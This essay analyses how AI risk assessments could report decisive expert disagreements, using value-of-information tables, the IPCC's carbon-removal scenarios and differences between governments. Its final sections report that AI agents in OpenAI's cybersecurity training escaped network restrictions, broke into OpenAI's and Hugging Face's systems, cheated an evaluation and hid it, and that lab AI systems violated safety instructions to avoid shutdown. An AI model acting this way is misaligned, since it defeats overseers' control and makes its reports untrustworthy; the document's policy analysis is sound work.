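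An assessor who starts with the two high figures gets the opposite result. Lowering either one reduces the risk from 0.16 to 0.04, so both disputes are cruxes. Two competent people could apply the same test to the same disputes and produce different lists only because one started out more worried about AI.

A proper calculation of the value of information reduces this problem because it averages over both figures instead of starting from one. If the government thinks the high and low figures are equally likely in each dispute and the disputes are independent, the average risk is 0.0625 and it should adopt the rule. With a cost of 5 and a loss of 100, learning the answer to one dispute is worth 1.25 and learning both is worth 1.5, so both disputes would stay on the list.

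But the problem returns if the government is more sceptical and gives each high figure less than a one-in-twelve chance. Learning either answer alone is then worth nothing, because neither would be enough to persuade the government to act. At a one-in-twenty chance, learning both is still worth 0.0275, or 27.5 million euros if the units are billions of euros. That would pay for a lot of research that would seem pointless if each answer were valued separately.

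Nobody knows how common such pairs are in disputes about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask participants how they would react if several questions came out the same way, so a combination of answers might close far more than 5% of the gap, or only slightly more. Testing every combination isn't practical, because the 28 questions in the previous section's map would make 378 pairs and 3,276 groups of three, and experts would tire before answering them all.

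It is better to start by comparing whole positions. In the table, the sceptical position implies a risk of 0.01 and the worried one implies 0.16. The threshold is between them, so the assessor knows that their differences include a crux and can compare the positions part by part to find it. Field's clusters suggest that there might not be many whole positions to compare.

Disagreements can be hard to break into parts because the two sides may not divide the problem in the same way. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, a post on the website LessWrong, makes this criticism of projects that compare people by asking them many conditional questions about one outcome. It suggests putting your own probabilities into another person's model. If two experts do this and still disagree as much as before, they disagree about at least one of the probabilities. If the disagreement disappears, it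 came from how their models were structured, which a list of disputed probabilities would have missed.

### Whether people move when the answer arrives

Identifying decisive disagreements depends on people predicting how they would react to evidence. An *adversarial collaboration* offers a fair check on such predictions because opponents agree in advance on what evidence should change each side's mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in these projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Some in the last group had learnt when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, a useful result that neither side had planned for.

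In the 2023 project on AI, a few participants changed their estimates for a reason they hadn't rated highly. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the eight weeks. Three said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Yet based on the concerned group's answers, a question about AI regulation had less than a fifth of the value of their top question. The regulation question may have been too narrow to cover what changed their minds, but an assessor would have seen only its low score.

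A dispute can still be a crux for a government even if experts don't change their minds when it is resolved, because that depends on what the government *should* do after learning the answer. But the assessor needs somebody's estimate of what the answer would imply. If experts predict their own reactions poorly, that estimate may be poor too, and the dispute may end up in the wrong part of the report.

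The 2030 questions will provide one check, if the institute asks the same 22 people again and compares their new estimates with the ones they predicted. That will show whether they knew what would change their beliefs, but not whether anyone can find disputes that change decisions.

Researchers could test whether analysts can identify decisive disagreements by taking an old assessment with, say, 40 disputes that research has since settled. Analysts who had read nothing published after it would pick the ten disputes they thought would be decisive for a given list of decisions. Another team would use the later evidence to work out which of the 40 answers should have changed a decision. If there were five, picking ten disputes at random would catch 1.25 of them on average, and four or more only about once in a hundred tries. Analysts who caught four would have shown some skill but missed a dispute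 that mattered, so the organisers should report both how many they caught and how many they missed. The test should also include pairs of disputes, to avoid repeating the mistake in the table.

Analysts who know nothing of recent events in AI would be hard to find, so a forward-looking version might be better. Officials would write down what they would choose today and which answers would change their choice. A second group would do the same for disputes picked at random or by how often newspapers mention them. Once the answers were known, researchers could see whose choices should have changed. They wouldn't have to wait until 2030 if they began with disputes about the present, such as the one over young people's jobs.

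## Whether choosing the decisions and options is a political act

Suppose the estate agent tells the two surveyors that the couple have already agreed to buy the house and only want to know how much to set aside for the roof. The surveyors would reasonably leave the crack out of their report, because it wouldn't change that sum. They would have applied the test for a decisive disagreement correctly. But the agent, who earns a commission only if the sale goes through, wouldn't have needed to mention subsidence to keep the most important dispute out of the report.

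The same could happen to an AI assessment even if its writers were perfect at spotting cruxes. The argument that ranking disagreements by decisiveness is partly political has three premises:

1. A disagreement is decisive only relative to a decision, a set of options and a set of values.
2. Evidence alone does not determine which decisions, options and values an assessment should use.
3. The choice of decisions, options and values influences what governments do.

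Whether a dispute is decisive depends on the decision and values chosen. This follows from the definition of a crux, and the specimen entry on jobs was an example. Other disputes depend less on that choice. The dispute over whether the chance of an accident is 2% or 20% is decisive for so many cheap measures that two people with quite different politics might both put it near the top of a list.

The conclusion also needs something that the premises leave out. A weather forecast influences what people do, and nobody calls it political. Choosing the options is political only if people with conflicting interests or values would choose differently and no finding could show which of them was right. (In this sense a town council's budget is political too, and the word is no accusation.)

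### What a mandate settles

An obvious reply is that evidence doesn't have to determine which decisions a report addresses, because someone else has already chosen them. If a parliament asks an agency whether to ban a pesticide, the parliament has chosen the decision, not the agency's scientists. The choice is still political, but the politicians who made it can be voted out.

The UN General Assembly restricted the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to "the non-military domain", so the panel leaves out autonomous weapons. It also treats the misuse of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate insofar as it concerns the military.

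The exclusion covers only some of the risks that matter to certain decisions. A government deciding whether companies may publish the weights of a powerful AI model (the numbers needed to run it) would want to know how much the model could help terrorists or a hostile army make a biological weapon. Much of the evidence would be the same for both. The panel can report a dispute about the terrorists but not one about the army, even if the risk from the army is what would change the government's mind. Still, governments imposed the limit in a public resolution, which they can amend, and the panel explains the limit in its report.

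But a mandate usually names subjects rather than decisions. After excluding military uses, the panel still has to choose which civilian decisions to write for and which options to mention. In its section on governance, for example, it considers where AI developers, governments and scientists could hold regular talks. It lists the existing venues, including AI summits and standards bodies, and calls each "thematic, partial and ad hoc", then describes a platform based at the United Nations as "one promising option". That may be a sensible suggestion, and the UN does not review the panel's findings. But the passage doesn't mention the option of a small group of the countries that train the most capable models, which an official might prefer.

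The International AI Safety Report shows even more clearly that a mandate can leave the choice open, because its scope changed between editions while its mandate stayed the same. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit, emphasised the safety risks of frontier AI but also recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The 2025 edition of the report covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues dropped all four topics in 2026, when they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks".

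In his foreword, Bengio writes that the change followed extensive consultation. He argues that rigorous analysis can be especially valuable in this domain because uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report will complement other efforts, including the UN panel. Both reasons are respectable. The first resembles the idea of the value of information, since people tend to gain most from advice where they know least. But an answer isn't valuable just because the question is uncertain. A government deciding whether AI companies must pay for the books they train on may gain more from learning a little about copyright than from learning a lot about a danger it has no plans to address.

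Dividing the work with the UN panel also carried some risk, because the panel had published nothing when the 2026 Safety Report came out. The panel's July report does cover human rights and the environment. It also describes how machine translation into or from Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A report on frontier AI could easily miss this kind of harm. So the division has partly worked, although a government now needs two reports to compare an emerging danger with a familiar one.

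Neither reason shows that uncertain, possibly catastrophic risks deserve an international report more than smaller, documented harms do. That depends on how a government weighs a small chance of a disaster against, for example, a family wrongly refused a benefit this year. The edition's 18 industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which all train models on text that other people wrote. About 30 civil society organisations also reviewed the text. The companies' involvement doesn't show that any of them asked for copyright to be dropped, and readers can't check because the foreword doesn't say whom the team consulted about the scope or what those consulted said.

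### Values in the answers and values in the questions

Philosophers of science disagree about whether scientists can keep values out of their work, and part of that argument applies directly to assessments. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide whether it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*.

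Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. A batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to laboratory animals, so no single standard of proof could suit everyone who uses the result. Jeffrey's division of labour fits crux-focused reporting well, because the experts supply the probability of an accident and the government compares it with its own threshold.

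Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and could be wrong about that too. Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by showing that scientists make such judgments long before they calculate a probability. In a study of dioxin, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about how many showed cancer. A pathologist who calls the borderline cases tumours makes it more likely that a regulator will restrict a harmless chemical, while one who doesn't makes it more likely that people will be poisoned.

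Probabilities are also hardest to estimate where they would matter most. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, discusses how economists who advise on climate policy should represent a catastrophe whose likelihood is uncertain. Some, most prominently Martin Weitzman, think the whole analysis should be built around avoiding catastrophe. An economist who models only the more likely outcomes has also made a choice, though a less noticeable one.

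Gregor Betz defended the traditional ideal in 2013, arguing that scientists can hedge their statements until nobody could reasonably doubt them, either by giving a range or by stating what would follow from an assumption. An expert who says the risk is between 1% and 60% hardly needs to weigh the consequences of being wrong. Frisch objects in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets* (2020) that such hedging can amount to avoiding responsibility, because scientists sometimes owe the public their judgment. A minister who would act on a risk above 5% couldn't tell from a range of 1% to 60% whether to act.

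These replies concern the answers scientists give, but the charge against crux-focused reporting concerns the choice of questions. Even people who want science to be free of values usually accept that values guide what scientists study. A post from the Rotman Institute of Philosophy argues that people should judge climate models by their practical usefulness as well as their accuracy, and that a model that isn't useful is deficient however accurate it is. A model's accuracy doesn't determine whom it should be useful to, or for what. So even if Jeffrey and Betz were right about everything in an assessment, its writers would still have made a value judgment when they chose the decisions.

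Rudner's argument also applies more strongly to crux-focused reporting than to cataloguing. To leave out a dispute, the writers have to accept the hypothesis that it would not change the government's choice. They can't report a probability instead, because they must either include the dispute or omit it. If they are 90% sure that a dispute about paperwork for small firms is irrelevant, they can probably drop it, but they should want to be much surer before dropping one about engineered pandemics. This suggests giving at least a sentence, which takes little space, to any dispute where a wrong omission could be disastrous.

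The obvious way to apply Betz's advice is to make the omission conditional, by saying "If these are the only options, this dispute doesn't matter." The conditional map does this throughout. *Climate science advice and values* (2024) describes the model of advice behind the map as an attempt to avoid the implications of inductive risk by leaving the final choice to policymakers. But policymakers can choose only among the alternatives the experts set out.

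The IPCC describes its work as relevant to policy, neutral about it and never prescriptive. In *Neutrality, Relevance, Prescription, and the IPCC* (2017), Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown find the claim to neutrality extremely misleading, and think that misunderstandings of it have damaged the IPCC's work and image. They want the IPCC to keep the word but use it in a sense that fits what the organisation does. The UN's AI panel omits "neutral" from its version of the slogan, though it also describes its mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political". A panel that doesn't tell governments what to do can still choose which options they read about.

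### How large-scale carbon removal became an option

The best-documented example of an assessment influencing which options governments consider comes from climate research. The issue came up in the IPCC's first years, when it was also debating how governments should respond to climate change. According to Pearce and Mahony (2023), some developing countries feared that Western dominance of climate science would let the West dictate the terms of global policy. In 1990 a separate committee took over the negotiations, and the IPCC adopted its rule against prescribing policy.

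*The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018) describes how hard the rule was to follow when the IPCC wanted new scenarios. Its earlier scenarios described how societies might develop without climate policy. In 2006 it decided to commission new ones from outside modellers, so that it would assess scenarios without producing them. Each new pathway would start from a chosen level of *radiative forcing* (the extra heat that the atmosphere traps, in watts per square metre), and modellers would then work out how the world might reach that level.

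At a 2007 meeting, experts disagreed about whether the lowest pathway should end at 2.9 or 2.6. Only one team had produced a pathway to 2.6, and even that team was unsure whether it was technically feasible. It relied on a massive expansion of bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, known as BECCS. Farmers would grow fuel crops, which absorb carbon dioxide, and power stations would burn the crops and bury the carbon. Nobody had tested this at close to the necessary scale.

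Malte Meinshausen, Bill Hare and others at the meeting argued that leaving out the lower pathway would be "policy prescriptive", because governments would then never consider that future or the policies leading to it. The IPCC agreed that the pathway deserved consideration and had a committee check its logic and calculations. The pathway was included after four modelling groups produced pathways to 2.6, all of which depended on BECCS.

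The committee did not require evidence that people would accept fuel crops across large areas of land. Beck and Mahony suggest that BECCS might not have got into the older scenarios, which emphasised how socially plausible a future was. To stay out of politics, the IPCC had distanced itself from producing scenarios, which may have made it easier for a speculative technology to enter them. The 2026 Safety Report also draws on scenarios and forecasts from other organisations, and borrowing them doesn't make their assumptions neutral.

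Fuss, Canadell and colleagues (2014), in *Betting on negative emissions*, counted 116 scenarios in the IPCC's next assessment consistent with keeping warming below 2°C. In 101 of them, the world had to remove more carbon dioxide than it emitted at some point after 2050. That count may leave out some scenarios with bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), because a country can also use BECCS to offset only part of its emissions. In the scenarios below 2°C, BECCS removed between 2 and 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2050, equivalent to 5% to 25% of the world's emissions in 2010.

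The figure of 101 out of 116 describes only the scenarios that modellers had produced, many of them with similar assumptions about costs. Readers can easily mistake it for an 87% probability that removal was necessary. Nappo, who studies how the IPCC uses collections of scenarios, warns that policymakers' changing interests and the constraints on modelling can lead to mismatched expectations.

In Beck and Mahony's account, the 2.6 pathway seemed to show that the world could still meet the 2°C target, and this informed the Paris Agreement of 2015. Governments came to discuss BECCS, which had been a modelling assumption, as a future policy. The choice also affected people differently, because governments that expect to remove carbon later can cut emissions more slowly now, which favours today's high emitters and leaves more of the work to future generations.

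This supports the premise that the choice of options influences governments, but doesn't prove it, because nobody can rerun the negotiations without the pathway. The European Union was already asking modellers about ambitious targets before the IPCC chose the pathway, so the modellers may have supplied a justification for something politicians wanted anyway. Beck and Mahony accept that the IPCC's work was not the only cause of the controversy.

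The modellers also have a good defence. Fuss and colleagues report that the pathways without carbon removal were all substantially more expensive, so leaving it out would have hidden the cheapest known route to the target. Evidence from outside economic models also supported the result. In a comparison of ten models of the Earth's climate and carbon cycle, which assume nothing about technology, meeting the target required net removal after 2050 in two-thirds of them. Fuss and colleagues called for a careful and rapid assessment of BECCS, and they distinguished this from a call to deploy it.

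Critics answer that a route that is cheap in a model may not exist in practice. An essay from the Oxford Martin School accepts that modellers may explore whatever they like, but calls it "reckless in the extreme" to put entirely speculative methods into scenarios for avoiding dangerous climate change. *A Review of Criticisms of Integrated Assessment Models*, by Gambhir, Butnar and colleagues, lists complaints that the models rely too much on particular technologies, represent real policies poorly and have unclear assumptions. *The role of the IPCC in assessing actionable evidence for climate policymaking*, by Mercure, Barker and Salas, concludes that the IPCC's process for analysing scenarios has been implicitly prescriptive.

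Meinshausen and his colleagues were surely right that leaving out the pathway would also have been a choice, so the IPCC had no neutral option. But it could have made the assumption clearer. Beck and Mahony report that Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who later helped lead the IPCC's work on physical science, acknowledged that the 2014 report on mitigation had not included negative emissions in a fully transparent way. If every mention of the 2.6 pathway had come with the words "provided that BECCS works on a scale nobody has tried", governments would have seen the warning whenever they saw the option.

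An AI assessment could make the same mistake. Suppose its writers compare ways of regulating AI and assume in every case that reliable methods for controlling advanced systems will exist by 2030. Light regulation will look adequate, much as slow emissions cuts do if one assumes that carbon removal will work. The dispute about whether the control methods will exist may never appear in the report, because the whole comparison assumes they will.

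### Whether a catalogue avoids the problem

Supporters of crux-focused reporting can fairly ask why only their selection counts as political, since a catalogue of the full range of views also leaves things out. Narrowing the Safety Report, for example, would have removed copyright from a catalogue as well as from a list of cruxes.

A list of cruxes does require more judgments, because its writers also have to settle on decisions, options, costs and values. An interested party can try to influence each of these extra judgments.

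If a catalogue leaves out a view, a reader may conclude that no serious expert holds it, whereas if a list of decisive disagreements leaves out a dispute, she may conclude that the dispute makes no difference to what her government should do. The writers can't know whether that second conclusion is right unless they know her government's options and priorities. This is arguably a difference in kind between the two omissions, although the writers can remove most of it by stating which options and priorities they assumed.

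People who catalogue the full range of views can publish their rules for including a view, but a busy official will read only a few entries, and nobody publishes the rules she uses to pick them. A catalogue may therefore move the political choice from the assessment to a ministry. The choice belongs there if the minister makes it knowingly, but if she doesn't, it is harder to see than it was in the assessment.

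### Removing an option to remove a dispute

An interested party could exploit the choice of options much as the estate agent did. Suppose a government faces a possible accident that would cost €100 billion. It can adopt a safety rule, impose a moratorium or do nothing. The rule costs €5 billion and prevents half the loss, while the moratorium costs €30 billion and prevents all of it. One camp puts the chance of an accident at 0.20, and another, equally credible, puts it at 0.60. The figures in brackets are total expected costs in billions of euros.

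| Options in the report | Best choice if 0.20 is right | Best choice if 0.60 is right | Best choice without knowing | Value of learning who is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, rule, moratorium | Rule (15) | Moratorium (30) | Rule (25) | 2.5 |
| Nothing, rule | Rule (15) | Rule (35) | Rule (25) | 0 |
| Nothing, moratorium | Nothing (20) | Moratorium (30) | Moratorium (30) | 5 |

The dispute is a crux when the report considers all three options. Suppose a company that would lose money under a moratorium persuades the writers, without challenging any estimate of risk, that no government would ever impose one. The writers delete that option, and the value of resolving the dispute falls to zero. A strictly crux-focused report would then omit the dispute, so readers would not learn that half the experts hold an estimate that would justify a moratorium.

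Campaigners for a moratorium could use the same tactic by getting the rule removed from the options as too weak to consider. The dispute would then seem twice as important as it is, and a government unsure which side was right would choose the moratorium instead of the rule.

A report can remove a dispute without deleting anything. If it overstates the cost of the moratorium as 36, the rule becomes the better choice under both camps' views, so the dispute no longer affects the decision. The same happens if the report claims that the rule would prevent 60% of the loss instead of half. Errors of that size would be hard to notice in an estimate for a policy that no country has tried.

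To let readers see whether options were removed for political reasons, an assessment would need to publish a register of every option proposed. For each option removed, the register would give the reason, who asked for the removal and any stake they had in the result. The final list isn't enough, because a reader who sees no moratorium on it can't tell whether anybody considered one. The reasons should distinguish between options that wouldn't work, options that would cost too much and options that governments are unlikely to choose. Experts can support the first two reasons with evidence about the option. The third is a prediction about what governments will do, and because governments read the report, leaving the option out may help the prediction come true.

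The most useful disclosure would be what happens when each deleted option is put back. In the example, one sentence would be enough: "If a moratorium costing 30 were available, the choice between it and the rule would depend on whether the risk is nearer 20% or 60%." Writers who had deleted the moratorium in good faith would lose nothing by printing this sentence. To expose inflated costs, they should also print the cost at which the choice changes, which is 35 for the moratorium. An official whose own economists put the cost at 25 would then know to reconsider the moratorium.

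Government advisers may speak less freely if their requests will be published in a register, and some will make requests by telephone before the record begins. The register would also omit any option that nobody proposed. Before settling the list of options, the writers could invite proposals from outsiders, including countries and groups with no seat on the panel, but someone would still need the authority to close the list.

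## Different governments now, and decisions not yet foreseen

Even if assessors published every option they deleted, they would still be writing one report for nearly two hundred governments, and a dispute that doesn't affect any government's choices this year may affect the choices of many governments next year.

### Three governments and four estimates

Suppose three governments are deciding whether to ban new AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) until outside testers have examined them. The *importer* is a small country that imports all its AI. Few of its companies use agents yet, so the ban would cost it only 1% of what it would lose in a serious accident. The *adopter* is a larger economy whose banks and factories already rely on agents, so the ban would cost it 5% of its loss. The *host* is home to a leading AI developer that would lose customers to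 foreign rivals, so the ban would cost it 30% of its loss. If the ban is sure to prevent the accident, the three decision thresholds are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.30.

Four groups of experts, all equally respectable, disagree about the probability of the accident.

| Experts' estimate | Should the importer adopt the ban? | Should the adopter? | Should the host? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | No | No | No |
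| 0.02 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.20 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.60 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each step down the table changes exactly one government's answer. The importer needs to know why some experts say 0.5% and others 2%, a dispute that most newspapers would ignore because both groups think an accident is very unlikely. The adopter can skip that dispute but needs to understand the one between 2% and 20%, and the host needs to understand the one between 20% and 60%. Whichever dispute the assessors explain, the explanation will help one government and be of no use to the other two.

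The disagreement between the least and most worried experts, 0.5% and 60%, is decisive for all three governments. But explaining why those two groups differ might do little to help the importer judge whether the truth is nearer 0.5% or 2%.

The four estimates fit on one line, and assessors should always print them so that a government that knows its own threshold can see which two estimates that threshold falls between. The explanations take more space, but an official can't judge whether 0.5% or 2% is more credible without reading what each group assumes about, for example, how often agents will obtain passwords they shouldn't have.

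### One ranking needs weights between governments

Suppose there are 120 importers with 5 million people each, 60 adopters with 60 million each and 5 hosts with 300 million each. An accident would cost each importer 5 billion euros, each adopter 100 billion and each host 2,000 billion. If the assessors have room to explain only one dispute, they have to decide how much weight to give each group of governments.

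| Dispute | Who needs it | Share of governments | Share of people | Share of money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% or 2% | Importers | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| 2% or 20% | Adopters | 32% | 63% | 36% |
| 20% or 60% | Hosts | 3% | 26% | 60% |

Each way of weighting puts a different dispute first, although nobody has changed an estimate or a threshold.

If every state counts equally in choosing which disputes to report, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has as much influence as India, with over 1.4 billion. This matches voting in the UN General Assembly, and it would fill the report with disputes that matter to small countries that buy their AI from others. If states are weighted by population, India alone would count for more than the hundred smallest countries together, so the report could leave out a dispute that should change policy in all hundred and include one that matters only to India's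 government.

The result of weighting by exposure depends on how the assessors measure exposure. The table measures it in money, which gives rich countries more weight because they have more to lose. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considers the global South disproportionately vulnerable to the misuse of AI, because countries there have fewer resources to limit the damage and recover. If the assessors measured each loss against a country's ability to absorb it, the importers' dispute might move from last place to first.

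An economist might instead add up the value of information, which is already in euros. If the two camps in each dispute are equally credible, learning which is right is worth 12.5 million euros to an importer, 1.5 billion to an adopter and 100 billion to a host. Across all the governments in each group, the totals are 1.5 billion euros for the importers' dispute, 90 billion for the adopters' and 500 billion for the hosts'. This method has no explicit weights, but it implicitly gives a euro lost in a poor country the same weight as a euro lost in a rich one. A report that used these totals to choose which disputes to explain would almost never explain the importers' dispute.

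The assessors could avoid some of this by explaining one dispute for every group before explaining a second for any. In the example, that would take three entries instead of one. A conditional map also reduces the problem, but its writers would still need weights to decide which entries to write first and which to leave for a less busy year.

### What governments are deciding in 2026

Real governments differ at least as much as the three in the example. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counts 107 notable AI models for 2025, of which institutions in the United States produced 59 and institutions in China 35. The panel reports that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It cites a finding by the UN's trade and development body that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of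 AI governance.

The figure of 118 matters for any list of decisive disagreements because assessors who consult governments at the main meetings will hear mostly from those that host developers or already regulate them. They could weight every state equally and still not learn what well over half of the world's governments are deciding. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, so some of those governments may not have a list of options to send. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel acknowledged in its July press release that governments rely on evidence and perspectives that don't necessarily reflect local realities.

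Two contrasts show how differently governments may read the same dispute. One concerns *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that after the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts such models, many AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. AI safety advocates worry about these models because users can sometimes remove the safeguards, and because the models are widely thought to be only three to six months behind the leading closed ones. If the US government is considering a ban, it needs to know whether open models will make such attacks common, as some experts expect.

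A country that depends on foreign AI may have to choose between downloading an open model and renting a closed one, though it has no leading model to ban. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points out that with an open-weight model, sensitive data can stay in the country and the producer can't withdraw access. A health ministry's choice might depend on a dispute about how likely a foreign supplier is to cut it off. A list of decisive disagreements drawn up for Washington would not include that dispute. Misuse of open models could still hurt the country, but its choice of model for its hospitals would do little to prevent that.

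Defenders may also want open models. According to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate the attack because the safeguards on commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic blocked the analysis. A government that worries more about defending its networks than about helping attackers might need experts to settle whether strict safeguards hinder defenders more than attackers.

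Governments also differ in how much control they have over developers. Straight Arrow reports that two members of the US Congress introduced a bill on shutdown controls in the week that OpenAI announced its part in the breach. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. Congress can impose this on US companies. Whether the law would work depends partly on whether a capable system could evade a shutdown. According to the UN panel's July report, AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

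According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Europe's rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blames. One of the models in the tests was unreleased. If the law doesn't cover such models, the European Union has to decide whether to extend it. To decide, it needs to know how much of the danger arises before a model is released.

Most other governments can do neither of these things. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists options for them, including regional AI safety institutes and placements that let their regulators learn elsewhere. The panel also finds that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. A regulator in East Africa might therefore need to know whether the results of English-language tests apply to fraud on a mobile payment service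 in a local language. Few experts in the countries that build the models have reason to debate that question, so even a catalogue of existing views might omit it.

### Decisions that governments share

Supporters of a single list can answer that governments make some of the most important decisions together. The September brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concerned the Hugging Face breach. The web page that presents the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, notes that an AI failure in one country can affect others, and that any company or government working alone would see too few incidents to spot all the new patterns.

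Joint incident reporting is a good example. Suppose investigators need to see five similar failures before they recognise a common cause, and ten countries have had two failures each. No country would recognise the cause on its own, but a shared register would contain twenty cases. If the register cost each country 0.1% of what an accident would cost it, and pooling the reports could prevent half of such accidents, the threshold for joining would be 0.2%. All four estimates in the earlier table are higher than that, so the differences between them should not stop the importer, the adopter or the host from joining.

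Other disputes would be decisive for all three governments, such as whether companies would hide incidents or report them only to a confidential register. A register is of little use if nobody reports to it. An assessment could explain these disputes to every government without choosing any weights. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already maintain incident databases, and that providers of high-risk systems on the European market will have to report serious incidents. Researchers could use those records to study what companies leave out.

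Governments have begun to discuss other joint decisions. On 21 September 2026, 22 countries adopted a declaration saying that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, pointed to a call for states to explore an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability levels. The UN AI Advisory Body had earlier called the need for global governance irrefutable, partly because companies build AI systems with materials from around the world and deploy these systems across borders.

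But 22 countries are only about a ninth of the UN's members, and countries that share a decision don't necessarily face the same costs. The host's companies would have the most incidents to report and the most business to lose by reporting them.

Governments also share a decision when one country's ban would protect the others. The host's threshold of 30% is based only on its own losses. Suppose the accident would start with agents from the host's developer, so that the host's ban would protect every country in the example. The ban would still cost the host 600 billion euros, but the loss it could prevent would rise from the host's 2,000 billion to 16,600 billion across all the countries. If the host gave foreign losses the same weight as its own, its threshold would fall to 3.6%. The dispute between 20% and 60% would then no longer affect its choice, while the dispute between 2% and 20%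 would become decisive. An entry in a conditional map would therefore have to specify whose losses are included. Importers have good reason to ask for both versions, because the host's decision may protect them better than anything they can do at home.

### When to keep a dispute that affects no current decision

A government's decisive disagreements also change over time, sometimes without new evidence about the danger. If better testing tools reduced the cost of the adopter's ban from 5% of the loss to 1.5%, the adopter should impose the ban at either 2% or 20%, so it would no longer need to know which figure was right. It would instead need to know whether 0.5% or 2% was right, a dispute it could previously ignore.

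New options also change which disputes matter. In early September 2026, assessors might have thought that no government would seriously consider slowing the development of the most capable AI. Then Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and within hours the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind supported him, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has been the idea's most vocal critic. Governments may still reject it, but a report that had left out every dispute relevant only to a slowdown would have been out of date within a day.

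Assessors can't foresee every such change, but they can use a simple rule to decide what to keep. Let q be the chance that a dispute becomes decisive for some government before the next report, L the cost to governments of not having an account of the dispute when that happens, and K the cost of keeping the account up to date until then. Dropping the dispute has an expected cost of q × L, while keeping it costs K whatever happens. The assessors should therefore keep it if:

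q × L > K

Suppose it costs 20,000 euros a year to keep one dispute on record, mostly to pay a researcher who checks for new evidence. If the dispute becomes decisive and the assessors have no account of it, governments will make worse choices until the next report, at a cost of 500,000 euros a week. Reports are annual and the change could come at any time, so governments will wait 26 weeks on average, which makes the expected loss, L, 13 million euros. The assessors should therefore keep any dispute whose chance of becoming decisive within the year is more than about one in 650. A dispute with a 1% chance is worth 130,000 euros to keep, over six times what it costs. One with a chance of one in 5,000 is worth only 2,600 euros, so they should drop it.

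These amounts are invented, and real assessors would find q hard to estimate for a single dispute. They could start with a past average. If three of 200 dormant disputes became decisive last year, 1.5% is a reasonable first guess for a similar dispute. Even if that guess is several times too high, the answer stays the same, because 1.5% is ten times the break-even chance.

The rule applies to the searchable record, where readers can easily skip an extra entry. In the summary for ministers, each added page takes the place of another, so a dispute may be worth keeping in the record but not important enough to include in the summary.

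L also depends on how much weight the assessors give each government. Suppose a dispute about AI safety in minority languages has a 5% chance of becoming decisive for importers, and leaving it out of the assessment would then cost each of them 100,000 euros. Assessors who think of one importer will value the entry at 5,000 euros and drop it. If all 120 importers would face the decision in the same year, the entry is worth 600,000 euros. Small countries are therefore likely to lose entries they need if the assessors consider governments one at a time.

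A single event can also make several disputes decisive at once. The Hugging Face breach gave governments new reasons to ask about open models, shutdown laws, unreleased models and developer liability within about a month. A panel that had recorded none of those disputes would have had to research them all at the same time, with the same staff.

### The July 2026 incident and the UN panel's brief

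The breach at OpenAI and Hugging Face suddenly made one dispute more important. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around restrictions on their network access, cheated an evaluation and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

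Experts had discussed the danger before it happened. According to Digital Watch, Bengio told a meeting of digital ministers in February that the rapid rise of autonomous agents was a key emerging risk. He mentioned agents that can work for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with one another. The panel warned in its report of 1 July that nobody could guarantee that agents would follow instructions, but none of the seven evidence gaps it listed as examples was about keeping control of agents. Anyone who treated that list as complete would have missed the question governments were asking three weeks later.

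The panel published its brief on 21 September as an advance unedited version. The brief covers misalignment, in which a capable system consistently pursues a goal its user didn't intend, and loss of control, which it defines as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen.

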